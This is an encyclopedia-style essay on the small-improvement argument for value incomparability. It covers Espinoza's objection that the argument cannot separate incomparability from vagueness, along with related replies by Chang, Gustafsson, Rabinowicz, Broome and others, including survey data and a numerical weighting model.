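# Espinoza's critique of the small-improvement argument for value incomparability

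## The small-improvement argument and its premises

The small-improvement argument, from the philosophy of value and decision theory (the study of rational choice), is meant to show that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This matters because standard decision theory assumes that a rational agent can rank any two options, and because many philosophers think that a justified choice requires comparing the options. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objected that the argument does not rule out the alternative that there is no settled fact about which option is better.

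The usual example is a choice of career. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks the reader to imagine one particular career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and to fill in the details until it is as plausible as possible that neither is the better career. If the lawyer's salary is then raised by $1,000, the legal career is better than it was, but it still does not seem better than the philosophical career. Yet if the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra $1,000 ought to have made the legal career the better one. A hard case is a comparison of this kind, where neither option seems better and a small improvement to one does not settle the matter.

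Chang applies one standard throughout the comparison, which is how good each career is as a legal career. If neither a career in public-interest law nor one in corporate law is a better legal career than the other, it does not follow that raising the public-interest salary by $1,000 makes that career the better legal career. This answers the objection that the $1,000 might improve the job only *as a legal career*, so that the standard of comparison shifts partway through the argument.

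### What "incomparable" means

"Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are the three standard relations, or the trichotomy. Comparability is the claim that one of them holds between any two options of the relevant kind. Chang uses "comparable" more broadly, for options between which any positive relation holds, and proposes a fourth such relation, parity. Options on a par are comparable in this wider sense, even though none of the three standard relations holds between them.

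The rival diagnosis relies on the idea of vagueness. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume *Value Incommensurability* (2022), uses the example "redder than". In a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, those at the red end are definitely redder than a reddish orange, those at the purple end definitely are not, and those in the middle are borderline. On the theory of vagueness that Broome adopts, a vague word has many sharpenings, which are admissible ways of making it precise. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate otherwise. If law is better than philosophy on some sharpenings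 of "better career" and worse on others, then it is neither true nor false that law is better, even though one of the standard relations holds on each sharpening.

Authors disagree about whether a pair like that counts as incomparable. For some it is enough that none of the three relations truly holds. Elizabeth Anderson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, calls goods incommensurable when comparing them would serve no practical purpose and the comparative judgement therefore has no truth value. Broome's "incommensurateness" likewise covers plain vagueness, and he keeps the label "hard" for pairs of which all three relations definitely fail. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* set the terms of the modern debate, draws the line more tightly. On his account all three relations must be false, and indeterminacy is a separate phenomenon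 that comes from language in general. Incomparability in this strict sense, with each relation determinately false, is the controversial claim. A person who says only that nothing true can be said about which career is better has not yet made it. (Raz writes "incommensurable" for the same thing. Chang keeps that word for options that share no common unit of measurement, which may still be rankable.)

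### The argument line by line

Let *a* be the legal career, *a+* the legal career with the extra $1,000, and *b* the philosophical career.

1. *a* is not better than *b*, and *b* is not better than *a*.
2. *a+* is better than *a*.
3. *a+* is not better than *b*.
4. If *a+* is better than *a*, and *a* and *b* are equally good, then *a+* is better than *b*.
5. Therefore *a* and *b* are not equally good.

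If *a* and *b* were equally good, lines 2 and 4 would imply that *a+* is better than *b*, which line 3 denies. So *a* and *b* are not equally good, and by line 1 neither is better than the other. The conclusion that they are incomparable also requires the trichotomy, the assumption that "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are the only ways options can compare. Chang rejects this assumption and holds that options can also be on a par.

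Line 4 is an instance of mixed transitivity, the principle that if *x* is better than *y*, and *y* and *z* are equally good, then *x* is better than *z*. Some papers call it P.I. transitivity, for "preferred" and "indifferent". It follows from the more familiar principle that "at least as good as" is transitive. Suppose *x* is better than *y*, and *y* and *z* are equally good. Then *x* is at least as good as *z*, by transitivity. If *z* were also at least as good as *x*, then *y*, which is at least as good as *z*, would be at least as good as *x*, contradicting the assumption that *x* is better than *y*. So *x* is better than *z*.

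The first three lines rest on judgements about cases, and judgements about very different careers are easy to get wrong. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans both object that philosophy may be the better career even though the chooser cannot tell, in which case the rational verdict is uncertainty. Chang replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. The drinker knows everything relevant and has authority over what tastes better to her. A sceptic can accept this reply for matters of taste and still insist that careers are different.

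Chang therefore has a second version that doesn't rely on a judgment about any particular pair. It starts with a legal career so well paid that it is better than the philosophical one, then lowers the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is worse. It is hard to believe that any single dollar could change law from worse than philosophy to better. So at some salary law must be neither. Suppose that at this salary the two careers are equally good. Fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would change law from worse to better, which we assumed it could not do. So the two careers are not equally good. Chang admits that this reasoning closely resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, and tries to explain the resemblance away. The argument also relies on mixed transitivity, since only that principle (with its mirror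 image for "worse") guarantees that fifty cents would upset an exact equality.

### Preferences first, values later

The argument was originally about preferences. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) was the first work to suggest adding a small bonus to one of two options between which a person seems indifferent, according to Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), which cites Gustafsson and Espinoza. In 1958 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version concerns a woman who is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. Like everyone else, she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa preferred to call the alternatives incomparable.

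Raz turned the pattern into a test for options that have value. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and there is, or could be, a third that is better than one of them but not better than the other. His example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Derek Parfit had already used a similar case, in which two poets and a novelist compete for a prize, to argue for the milder claim of "rough" equality. The name "small-improvement argument" comes from Chang, who defended the argument in an Oxford thesis before the 2002 article. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) ranks it as the most powerful argument for incomparability but still rejects incomparability.

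The thesis also shows why the preference version and the value version need separate treatment. In the preference version, the lines report what an agent prefers, and the conclusion is that the agent has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that is not indifference because it persists when one option is slightly improved. If a rational agent can have such a gap, then rationality does not require completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. But nothing follows about the options themselves, since an agent who must choose quickly, or who knows that she will never learn all the relevant facts, may rationally prefer neither option even though one is better. The first three lines of the value version therefore need their own justification.

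### Running the argument backwards

Both versions assume mixed transitivity, and Raleigh objects that this assumption is unjustified. Completeness and transitivity are both axioms of standard decision theory, so a defender of completeness can use the same hard case to argue against mixed transitivity. The agent prefers neither *a* nor *b*, so completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between them. The agent also prefers *a+* to *a*. Mixed transitivity would then require the agent to prefer *a+* to *b*, but the agent does not, so mixed transitivity is false.

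The reversed argument is as valid as the original. The hard case shows that its judgements, completeness and mixed transitivity cannot all hold. One can reject completeness, as the incomparabilist does, reject transitivity, or side with Regan and deny that a fully rational agent would make those judgements. Raleigh calls the argument a red herring because choosing among these options requires independent reasons. The charge is fair against textbook presentations that treat the argument as sufficient on its own to refute completeness, but it leaves open whether the independent reasons favour transitivity.

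Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, offer a version of the argument that is supposed to do without transitivity. Assume for the sake of contradiction that *a* = *b*. Since *a+* is not better than *b*, substituting *a* for *b* implies that *a+* is not better than *a*. But *a+* is better than *a*, so *a* and *b* are not equal. *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli 2017) adds that first-order logic suffices for this result. Raleigh replies that the equals sign here does not mean identity. Logic lets one swap two names for the same thing, but the legal and philosophical careers are two things assumed to be equally good. Swapping them inside a comparison requires a further principle, that equally good items are interchangeable in all comparisons of the same kind, and that principle entails mixed transitivity. Raleigh is right, so this version still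 assumes mixed transitivity, though in a rule of inference and not as a listed premise.

### How people judge hard cases

Messerli and Reuter mainly wanted to find out whether non-philosophers make the judgements the argument relies on. They recruited participants online and gave each either a hard case or an easy one. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, while 97 compared careers at two similar New York law firms. Everyone answered three questions: how the two options compare, how they compare once one of them comes with two additional holidays, and how the option with the holidays compares with the same option without them. They could answer "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". A second study used the same design, with one dollar instead of the holidays. In it, 105 people compared going out with friends with doing sports,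 and 104 compared two fitness clubs.

Only the people who had answered "neither" to the opening question matter for the comparison. With the two law firms, 78 of them (84.7%) switched to the firm that offered the holidays, and 9 stayed neutral. With lawyer and artist, most stayed neutral (33 of 42), and 9 switched. In the second study, a dollar led 77.4% to choose one fitness club over the other, but 60% stayed neutral despite the dollar when the choice was between friends and sports. So most people respond to the two kinds of case differently, as the argument predicts.

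Support for the remaining premise, that *a+* is better than *a*, was weaker. Of the 33 people who stayed neutral between lawyer and artist, 20 said that the legal career with extra holidays was better than the same career without them, which is not significantly above chance. In the second study the figure was 70.8%, which is significantly above chance. In the 2017 follow-up, which used a 5% discount, the answer depended on the stakes. Among people facing a hard case, 17 of 29 preferred a discounted course of study to the same course at full price, but only 6 of 21 preferred a discounted drink and 3 of 14 a discounted event. Hardly anyone can doubt that a cheaper drink is the better deal, and when Reuter and Messerli asked a new group only this question, between 85% and 91% chose the discount in every scenario. The low figures probably arose because people who had already answered "neither"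 twice went on to answer it again.

Messerli and Reuter describe people who accept all three judgements as violating transitivity. These people violate negative transitivity rather than mixed transitivity. Under negative transitivity, if *a+* is not better than *b*, and *b* is not better than *a*, then *a+* is not better than *a*. Anyone who believes in incomparability also rejects this principle, and can keep mixed transitivity without difficulty. The data also cannot decide between Raleigh's two directions of argument, because people would answer "neither better nor worse" for equal options as well as for incomparable ones. Messerli and Reuter infer that people who ignored the sweetener had not regarded the original options as equally good, but this inference assumes that a sweetener breaks a tie between equals.

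In their third study, Messerli and Reuter tried to test for incomparability itself. They asked 71 people who were neutral between law and architecture how many additional holidays would persuade them to choose one career over the other. The average was about nine days, and the number did not correlate with how much the person valued holidays (*r* = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter reason that if the careers were strictly incomparable, the holidays alone would determine the choice, so people who value holidays more should need fewer of them. Because they found no such pattern, they favour parity or rough equality. This evidence is thin because it is a null result from a single scenario, and because strict incomparability between two careers does not imply that a much improved version of one is still incomparable with the other.

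### Reasons for keeping transitivity

The best reason to keep mixed transitivity in the value version is that it seems to be part of what "equally good" means. Chang expresses this as a substitution principle, on which two items that are equally good in some respect stand in the same value relations, in that respect, to everything else. The reversed argument is inconsistent with this principle. It implies that the philosophical career is exactly as good as the legal career and also exactly as good as the legal career plus $1,000, even though the legal career is better with the extra $1,000 than without it. This relation is hard to tell apart from Parfit's rough equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines by the same failure of mixed transitivity. The reversed argument therefore preserves completeness largely by extending "equally good" to the cases that the incomparabilist considers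 incomparable.

Raleigh lists many serious opponents of transitivity. Some construct long series of options in which each step makes a negligible difference but the first and last options are far apart. Others, such as Larry Temkin, hold that an option has value only relative to what it is compared with, so different considerations can count in different comparisons. If Temkin is right, the substitution principle has no foundation. The series of tiny steps are less threatening to the value version. As Chang observes, one more grain of sugar makes coffee sweeter even if the drinker cannot taste the difference. The drinker's indifference is not transitive across such a series, but the degrees of sweetness stay in order.

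The matter is more open for preferences. If "indifferent" means only that a person would pick either option, then de Sousa's woman is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and between her virtue and $1,500, so mixed transitivity fails as a description of her. Decision theorists usually defend transitivity as a norm by appeal to money pumps, which are series of acceptable trades that leave an agent with something she likes less than what she started with. Raleigh points out that those arguments assume completeness, so they cannot help anyone choose between the two axioms. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to choosing rationally. Robert Aumann, who worked out a utility theory without completeness in 1962, thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms and hard to accept even as an ideal.

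## Espinoza's objections and the direct replies

In the 2008 paper, Espinoza does not challenge transitivity but asks what a hard case gives anyone reason to believe. Suppose a graduate compares the legal career with the philosophical one and is unwilling to call the legal career better. She would be unwilling if the claim that it is better were false, but also if the legal career were a borderline case of "better", which would make the claim neither true nor false. Her reaction therefore supports only the claim that the legal career is not determinately better, which is weaker than the claim that it is determinately not better. Espinoza thinks that "worse than" and "equally as good as" can be vague too, so the same point applies to all three relations.

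### The argument with weaker premises

If hard cases support only the weaker kind of claim, the small-improvement argument must rely on claims of that kind. In words, the argument then runs as follows.

1. It is not determinate that *a* is better than *b*, and it is not determinate that *b* is better than *a*.
2. It is determinate that *a+* is better than *a*.
3. It is not determinate that *a+* is better than *b*.
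4. If it is determinate that *a+* is better than *a*, and determinate that *a* and *b* are equally good, then it is determinate that *a+* is better than *b*.
5. So either it is not determinate that *a* and *b* are equally good, or it is not determinate that *a+* is better than *a*.
6. Therefore it is not determinate that *a* and *b* are equally good.

Line 4 is mixed transitivity applied on every sharpening. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4. In symbols, it is ¬D(*a*E*b*) ∨ ¬D(*a+*B*a*), where D means "it is determinate that", E means "equally good" and B means "better". The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed this formula as a correction to the one Espinoza printed. Line 2 excludes the second half of line 5, which leaves line 6.

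The reasoning is valid, but it does not establish strict incomparability. Lines 1 and 6 imply that none of the three relations determinately holds, while strict incomparability requires that each of them determinately fails. For example, neither a man with thinning hair nor a man with a full head of hair is determinately bald, but only the second is determinately not bald. Lines 1 and 6 do not settle which of these cases the careers resemble.

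A defender of incomparability could restore the strict conclusion by strengthening the premises. According to Andersson's *How It All Relates* (2017), the defender would have to show that it is determinately false that *a* is better than *b*, determinately false that *b* is better than *a*, and determinately true that *a+* is better than *a*. The list should also require that *a+* is determinately not better than *b*, since otherwise *a* and *b* could still be exactly equal. Andersson thinks it is far from easy to establish all this for any three items, because someone who regards the case as vague can always reply that it is indeterminate how the items compare.

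### Scoring the careers

A small numerical model makes the objection concrete. Suppose only salary and interest matter to how good a career is. The legal career scores 70 for salary and 50 for interest, the philosophical career scores 50 and 70, and the legal career with the raise scores 71 and 50. Let *w* be the weight of salary and 1 − *w* the weight of interest. The overall scores are then

- *a*: 70*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 20*w*
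- *b*: 50*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 20*w*
- *a+*: 71*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 21*w*

Suppose also that the meaning of "better career" does not fix *w* exactly, and that any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is an admissible way to make it precise. (Andersson notes that "balder than" is similar, because it depends on both how much hair a man has and how evenly it covers his head.) The legal career is better than the philosophical one when *w* is above 0.5. With the raise, it is better when *w* is above 20/41, or about 0.488.

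| Weight of salary | *a* | *b* | *a+* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 58 | 62 | 58.4 | *b*, then *a+*, then *a* |
| 0.49 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 60.29 | *a+*, then *b*, then *a* |
| 0.50 | 60 | 60 | 60.5 | *a+*, then *a* and *b* level |
| 0.60 | 62 | 58 | 62.6 | *a+*, then *a*, then *b* |

Every weight gives a complete ranking, so on every weight one of the three standard relations holds between the legal and the philosophical career. Yet the model has all the features of a hard case. Law is better on some weights and worse on others. A one-point raise increases the share of the admissible range on which law is better from 50% to about 56%, but law is still worse on other weights. The raise would have to exceed ten points for law to be better on every weight.

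On the original premises, neither *a* nor *b* is better than the other, which is true only at weight 0.5, and *a+* is not better than *b*, which is true only at weights up to 20/41. No weight makes both claims true, so the original premises taken together are determinately false, even though neither of these two claims is determinately false by itself. The weaker premises, by contrast, are all true. Someone who accepted the original premises one by one because none of them sounded wrong would have accepted a set of claims that cannot all be true.

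The same numbers also fit strict incomparability. Suppose that "better" is precise, and that one career is better than another only if it scores higher on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, while two careers are equally good only if they score the same on every weight. Then it is false that law is better, false that philosophy is better, and false that they are equally good. The raise makes the legal career better than it was, but still not better than the philosophical career. Mixed transitivity also holds, since it holds on each weight. The original premises and their conclusion are therefore all true.

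Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008) provides a precedent for this second reading. It models value relations by what all rationally permissible preference orderings have in common. If it is reasonable to prefer law and also reasonable to prefer philosophy, neither is better, and Rabinowicz would call them on a par. On the first reading, the range of weights represents the meanings that "better" could have, while on the second it represents reasonable priorities, which must all agree before anything counts as better. On either reading, we would expect a person who will not rank law against philosophy, with or without the raise, to still rank the better-paid legal job over the worse-paid one. This is what Espinoza means by saying that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

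### Whether a possibility is enough

Gustafsson agrees that the small-improvement argument fails because of indeterminacy, but rejects Espinoza's version of the objection. He reads Espinoza as relying on the mere possibility of evaluative indeterminacy, which he thinks does not defeat the argument. He claims instead that some of the comparisons the argument uses might be indeterminate.

"Better" could be vague in some comparisons and still give a definite answer about these two careers, just as "tall" is vague but a seven-foot man is definitely tall. The original argument has the premise that law is not better than philosophy, and showing that a weaker premise would not lead to the same conclusion does not refute it. An objector has to make it plausible that vagueness affects the very comparisons in the argument. This is not hard to do with careers, because the meaning of "better" does not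 obviously settle how much extra salary makes up for less interesting work.

Gustafsson's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the mere possibility of vagueness shows that a premise is false. It is less effective against the claim in Espinoza's abstract that the argument does not *establish* strict incomparability. To establish strict incomparability, a defender of the argument needs a reason to think its premises are determinately true, and a feeling that neither career is better is not yet such a reason.

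Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, puts a related point in a form that avoids this dispute. (Espinoza's 2008 paper cites an unpublished draft by Rabinowicz from 2005, on vagueness and small improvements.) His example compares Mozart with Michelangelo as artists. The improved option is a Mozart who lived a little longer and had time for another Requiem and a couple of operas. Rabinowicz observes that three claims are compatible with one another:

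- it is indeterminate whether Mozart and Michelangelo are equally good;
- it is determinate that the longer-lived Mozart is better than the actual one;
- it is indeterminate whether the longer-lived Mozart is better than Michelangelo.

All three claims are also compatible with it being determinate that one of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo. The improved Mozart therefore rules out an exact tie only if we can definitely say that he is not better than Michelangelo. Gustafsson adds that none of this conflicts with the transitivity of "better" and "equally good". The career model confirms both points, because the corresponding three claims hold in it and each weight produces an ordinary numerical ranking.

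Rabinowicz's wording is more exact than Espinoza's premises. "It is indeterminate whether *a* is better" rules out that *a* is determinately not better, whereas "it is not determinate that *a* is better" allows it. Rabinowicz describes vagueness in all the places where the argument needs definite answers, while Espinoza describes only what we are entitled to say, which people who believe in vagueness and people who believe in incomparability both accept. Rabinowicz also concludes only that it is difficult to show conclusively that a particular case is one of incommensurability. Most of his paper defends the view that incommensurability can exist alongside vagueness.

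### The wider definition of incomparability

Espinoza claims only that the argument fails to establish incomparability "in a stricter sense". This qualification matters because wider senses are common. Even Raz, who treats indeterminacy as a separate phenomenon, gives a broad definition, on which two options are incomparable if it is neither true that one is better nor true that they are of equal value. Andersson points out that an indeterminate pair satisfies this definition, as does a pair on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a still looser use, in which "incommensurable" is an umbrella term for comparability problems in general, and notes that such a broad use makes the term less precise.

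The objection no longer applies if incomparability is defined in Raz's broad wording. That definition requires only that none of the three relations truly holds, which is what lines 1 and 6 of the weaker argument imply on Broome's theory of vagueness. A defender of incomparability can therefore keep the argument by settling for the broader conclusion.

She gives up the denial of comparability. In the career model, none of the three relations truly holds, yet it is true that law is better, worse or equally good, because one or another of them holds on each weight. Strict incomparability makes that "or" statement false. Critics of the theory often start with its odd feature that an "or" statement can be true when none of its parts is.

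Retreating from incomparability to indeterminacy may make little difference to someone choosing a career. Espinoza begins from the common assumption that moral deliberation requires comparable alternatives. But if it is indeterminate how two careers compare, a person still cannot truthfully justify choosing one by saying that it was better. She can say that one of the careers is at least as good as the other, but she cannot say which.

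### Margins of error

Espinoza has another objection, which would apply even if every comparison had a definite answer. It rests on a margin-of-error principle: if a claim about how two options compare is true, but false in sufficiently similar cases, then nobody is in a position to know it. Similarly, a spectator looking round a stadium can know that it holds more than 5,000 people, but she cannot know by looking that it holds exactly 23,417, because it would look the same with one more person.

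If the correct weight is exactly 0.5, both careers score 60, and the first premise, that neither is better, is true. Adding a single point of salary makes it false. The two cases are very similar, so by Espinoza's principle nobody could know the first premise. The particular numbers don't matter. If one of the three standard relations always holds, "neither is better" is true only when there is an exact tie, and a small enough change will break any tie without anyone noticing its effect on the overall comparison.

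Chang answered earlier doubts of this kind with the example of a coffee and tea drinker who has authority over her own tastes. This reply is less effective against Espinoza, because the margin-of-error principle requires only that the drinker's judgement be insensitive to very small differences, not that she lack information about the drinks. Such insensitivity could affect judgements about tastes as well as careers.

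But the principle is much less of a threat to the argument if the careers really are incomparable. On the demanding reading, "better" means better on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. With the other scores unchanged, the legal career is then neither better nor worse than the philosophical one for any salary score from 63⅓ to 80. The actual score is 70, so a point more or less does not change the verdict. The first premise stays true in all the similar cases, and the principle does not rule out our knowing it. Whether we can know the premises therefore depends on whether the options are incomparable, which is what the premises were supposed to settle. Espinoza's principle cannot show on its own that we don't know the premises, but it does make it hard for defenders of the argument to assume from the start that we do.

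Raz would resist the whole approach. He holds that people who refuse to rank two options are making a judgement about them. In a passage that Andersson quotes, he complains that looking for a hidden ranking behind the refusal "bypasses and ignores it". His objection has some force, since anyone who treats every such refusal as a mistake needs to explain why people make it. But people also decline to rank options because they cannot tell how they compare, and the refusal alone does not show which reason they have.

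Rabinowicz also keeps the objections from ignorance and vagueness separate. He can do so because he rejects the theory that a vague statement has a definite truth value that we cannot discover. For someone who accepts that theory, Espinoza's two objections are more or less the same.

### Reasons that do not add up

The preference version of the argument uses premises about what rationality permits to argue against the claim that rationality requires completeness. Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010) raise a further objection to this version in *Conflicting reasons in the small-improvement argument*. They allow that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but deny that these reasons support believing the premises together.

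Some reasons support each of two claims separately but give little support to both together. A wet street is a reason to think that it has rained, and also a reason to think that the street cleaners have been past. It is a poor reason to think that both have happened, because once we assume the rain, the wet street is hardly any evidence about the cleaners. To support two claims together, the reasons for one must still support it when we assume the other is true. The version of the essay in Gustafsson's thesis, *Preference and Choice* (2011), follows this structure, and a central section discusses the reasons to believe the second premise, assuming the first.

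The argument's two main premises are that rationality requires mixed transitivity and that a rational agent may have the preferences of a hard case. As Raleigh notes, Gustafsson and Espinoza saw that these premises conflict with the claim that rationality requires complete preferences, but did not run the argument backwards.

De Sousa's example suggests how the reasons might conflict. Before calling the woman's alternatives incomparable, de Sousa describes her as indifferent between her virtue and either sum of money. Many readers will find her reasonable on the first description, as someone who does not mind whether she keeps her virtue or takes the money. But this judgment implies that a rational person may violate mixed transitivity. If we assume that no rational person may do so, we need a different reason to approve of her preferences.

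One could also say that the woman is reasonable because virtue and money are too different for her to weigh against each other. This reason is compatible with mixed transitivity, but it is very close to the argument's conclusion, so a defender of completeness is unlikely to grant it. The objection therefore seems strongest against people who rely on the bare intuition that hard-case preferences are acceptable, without asking whether they are thinking of indifference or of a preferential gap.

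Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that one can avoid the conflict by modifying one of the two premises. One such change would replace the claim that rationality requires mixed transitivity with the claim that if rationality requires completeness, it also requires mixed transitivity. Suppose rationality does require completeness. Then it also requires mixed transitivity, and no agent with hard-case preferences can meet both requirements. So if those preferences are rational, rationality does not require completeness. The argument then works without assuming outright that rational preferences are transitive, so the first description of de Sousa's woman can still be a reason for approving of her preferences.

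The conditional premise is also easier to defend. If the woman is indifferent in both comparisons, she has no objection to giving up $1,500 for her virtue and then giving up her virtue for $1,000, which leaves her $500 poorer. Raleigh objects that money pumps presuppose completeness, but the premise already supposes completeness, so a defense of it can too. People who think that complete preferences can be rational without being transitive will still reject the premise, and they have to explain what is wrong with the woman's two trades.

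## Whether hard comparisons are vague comparisons

Espinoza's objection requires only that a hard case could be indeterminate. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), defends the stronger thesis that hard cases are indeterminate and that no two options are strictly incomparable in value. If he is right, the conclusion of the small-improvement argument is false rather than merely unproved.

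### The collapsing principle

Broome's original 1997 argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, states it as follows: if it is false that *y* is more F than *x*, and not false that *x* is more F than *y*, then *x* is more F than *y*. For example, if it is false that philosophy is a better career than law, and not false that law is better than philosophy, then law is better.

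To see how this excludes strict incomparability, suppose that the philosophical career stays fixed while the lawyer's salary rises gradually, and that at some salary the two careers are strictly incomparable. Philosophy is then definitely not better, and remains so at every higher salary, because more money only helps law. Eventually law becomes definitely better. Since "better" is vague, law should be borderline better at salaries just below that point. But at any such salary it is false that philosophy is better and not false that law is better, so the collapsing principle implies that law is better, which means the case is not borderline. A range of incomparable salaries would therefore need a sharp upper edge. Broome thinks that "better" has no sharp edges, and concludes that there is no such range.

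Gustafsson finds the collapsing principle implausible. Suppose that being bald makes someone a worse cavalier, and that two prospective cavaliers are alike except that *A* is clearly not bald and *B* is borderline bald. *B* is certainly not better than *A*. Whether *A* is better depends on whether *B* is bald, which is indeterminate, so it should also be indeterminate whether *A* is better. But the principle implies that *A* is definitely better.

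A defender could reply that *B* is at least balder than *A*, so the two differ in a way that matters. Erik Carlson worked out that this reply needs a version of the principle for simple adjectives. Applied to "bald", it implies that anyone who is bald or borderline bald is balder than anyone who is definitely not bald. He also adapted the example to refute this version. Suppose *B* is definitely bald, *A* is borderline, and a full head of hair is all that either man needs to be a good cavalier. It is false that *B* is good and not false that *A* is good, so the new version implies that *A* is definitely the better cavalier, even though it is indeterminate whether *A* has the hair that would make him better.

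Henrik Andersson defends the new version with a parallel example of two philosophers, one narrow-minded and one borderline narrow-minded. He says they definitely differ, because the first is more narrow-minded. Gustafsson objects that this answer relies on the principle in dispute. Andersson would have a good reply if a cavalier became steadily worse as he lost hair. But in Gustafsson's example only being bald counts, so it is hard to see what makes *A* definitely better.

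One counterexample that fails is Chang's, which uses "much heavier than". A 10-kilo suitcase is clearly not much heavier than a 14-kilo one, but it may be borderline whether the 14-kilo one is much heavier than the 10-kilo one. Gustafsson replies that the principle covers only comparatives, and that "much heavier than" is not one, since we can say "somewhat heavier" but not "somewhat much heavier".

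Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a better example in *The case for comparability*. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is currently indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and the statue is not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Applying the collapsing principle twice implies that the statue's weight is strictly between the two, as if only some of the crown belonged to it.

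The career model conflicts with the principle too. If the lawyer's salary score is exactly 80, law and philosophy tie when salary has a weight of 0.4, and law is better at every higher weight. Philosophy is not better at any weight, but because of the tie, law is not determinately better.

Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true, mainly because of Luke Elson's example about choosing holiday destinations. He considers the other counterexamples less conclusive but still effective. He thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases and that it therefore provides some evidence for his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the counterexamples weaken his argument and that we should be cautious about accepting his conclusion.

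Carlson, and later Andersson and Anders Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle is enough. It has the same "if" clause but concludes only that *x* is either more F than *y* or equally F. This fits the cavaliers, the statue and the career model. It also almost rules out strict incomparability. Suppose that law is borderline better than philosophy at two salaries above an incomparable range. By the weaker principle, law at the lower salary is definitely at least as good as philosophy. Law at the higher salary is better still, so it is definitely better than philosophy, which contradicts the supposition that it was borderline. There could therefore be at most one borderline salary, which would hardly count as vagueness.

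Andersson and Herlitz defend the weaker principle. Broome sees no reason to keep it once the original is rejected, and an incomparabilist can describe how it might fail. Suppose "better" means better on every reasonable weight, and it is vague whether the reasonable weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0.35 to 0.65. If the lawyer's salary score is 81, law is better than philosophy on the narrower range and incomparable with it on the wider one, while philosophy is better on neither. Vagueness and strict incomparability can therefore coexist, as Rabinowicz also maintains. Broome needs a further reason to think that "better" does not work this way.

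### Sartre's student

Hard comparisons also seem to come in degrees, which is a further reason to think they are vague. As the lawyer's salary rises through the range where neither career is definitely better, law seems to gain steadily on philosophy. Vagueness explains this, because each raise makes law better on more sharpenings. If the careers are strictly incomparable in part of the range, law is neither better nor worse throughout that part, and the gain seems to stop there. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, since something other than vagueness might explain the degrees. The reasonable weights could explain them, because law scores higher than philosophy on more of these weights as the salary rises, even while the careers remain incomparable.

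Broome puts more weight on a puzzle about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route on the first day but chooses to stay. The next day that route has closed, and he decides to leave by a more dangerous one. If staying is neither better nor worse than either journey, neither choice looks wrong. Yet he ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safer one.

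If the options are strictly incomparable, Broome cannot find a convincing account of what the student did wrong, but if "better" is vague, the student must have made a mistake. On any sharpening, either the safe journey is better than staying, or staying is at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one. So on every sharpening he chose a worse option on one of the two days, although there may be no fact about which day. Broome does not conclude that the student had to stay on the second day. He may have regretted staying and left to correct that decision, in which case most of the fault could lie with his first choice.

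Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter in the same 2022 volume, denies that such a person must have made a mistake. Her example is someone who chooses interior design over banking, and then chooses banking without a year-end bonus over interior design. Chang calls the loss "normative leakage" and thinks that a rational person may accept it. She imagines a world in which one option is always better or the two are exactly tied. People there could discover what they ought to do, but could never determine it for themselves. On her view, hard choices allow us to change direction in life, even at a loss.

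This shows why someone might want to have hard choices of Chang's kind, but it doesn't show that we have them. Broome's student can also change his mind, but he cannot say afterwards that he chose well both times. Broome finds it intuitive that something has gone wrong in these sequences, and Chang finds it intuitive that nothing has, so the sequences are weak evidence for either theory.

### Whether a stipulation settles the matter

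Chang's earlier objections to vagueness, from 2002, concern what hard cases are like for the person facing them. One is about phenomenology, or how the cases seem to us. We are inclined to say that it is unclear whether a borderline bald man is bald, but when we compare two very different careers, Chang thinks, it seems definite that neither is better. It is difficult to know how many people share this impression. Messerli and Reuter's participants could not answer that it was unclear. Even a confident "neither" is weak evidence, because people also say that a man is neither bald nor not bald without meaning that both descriptions are definitely false.

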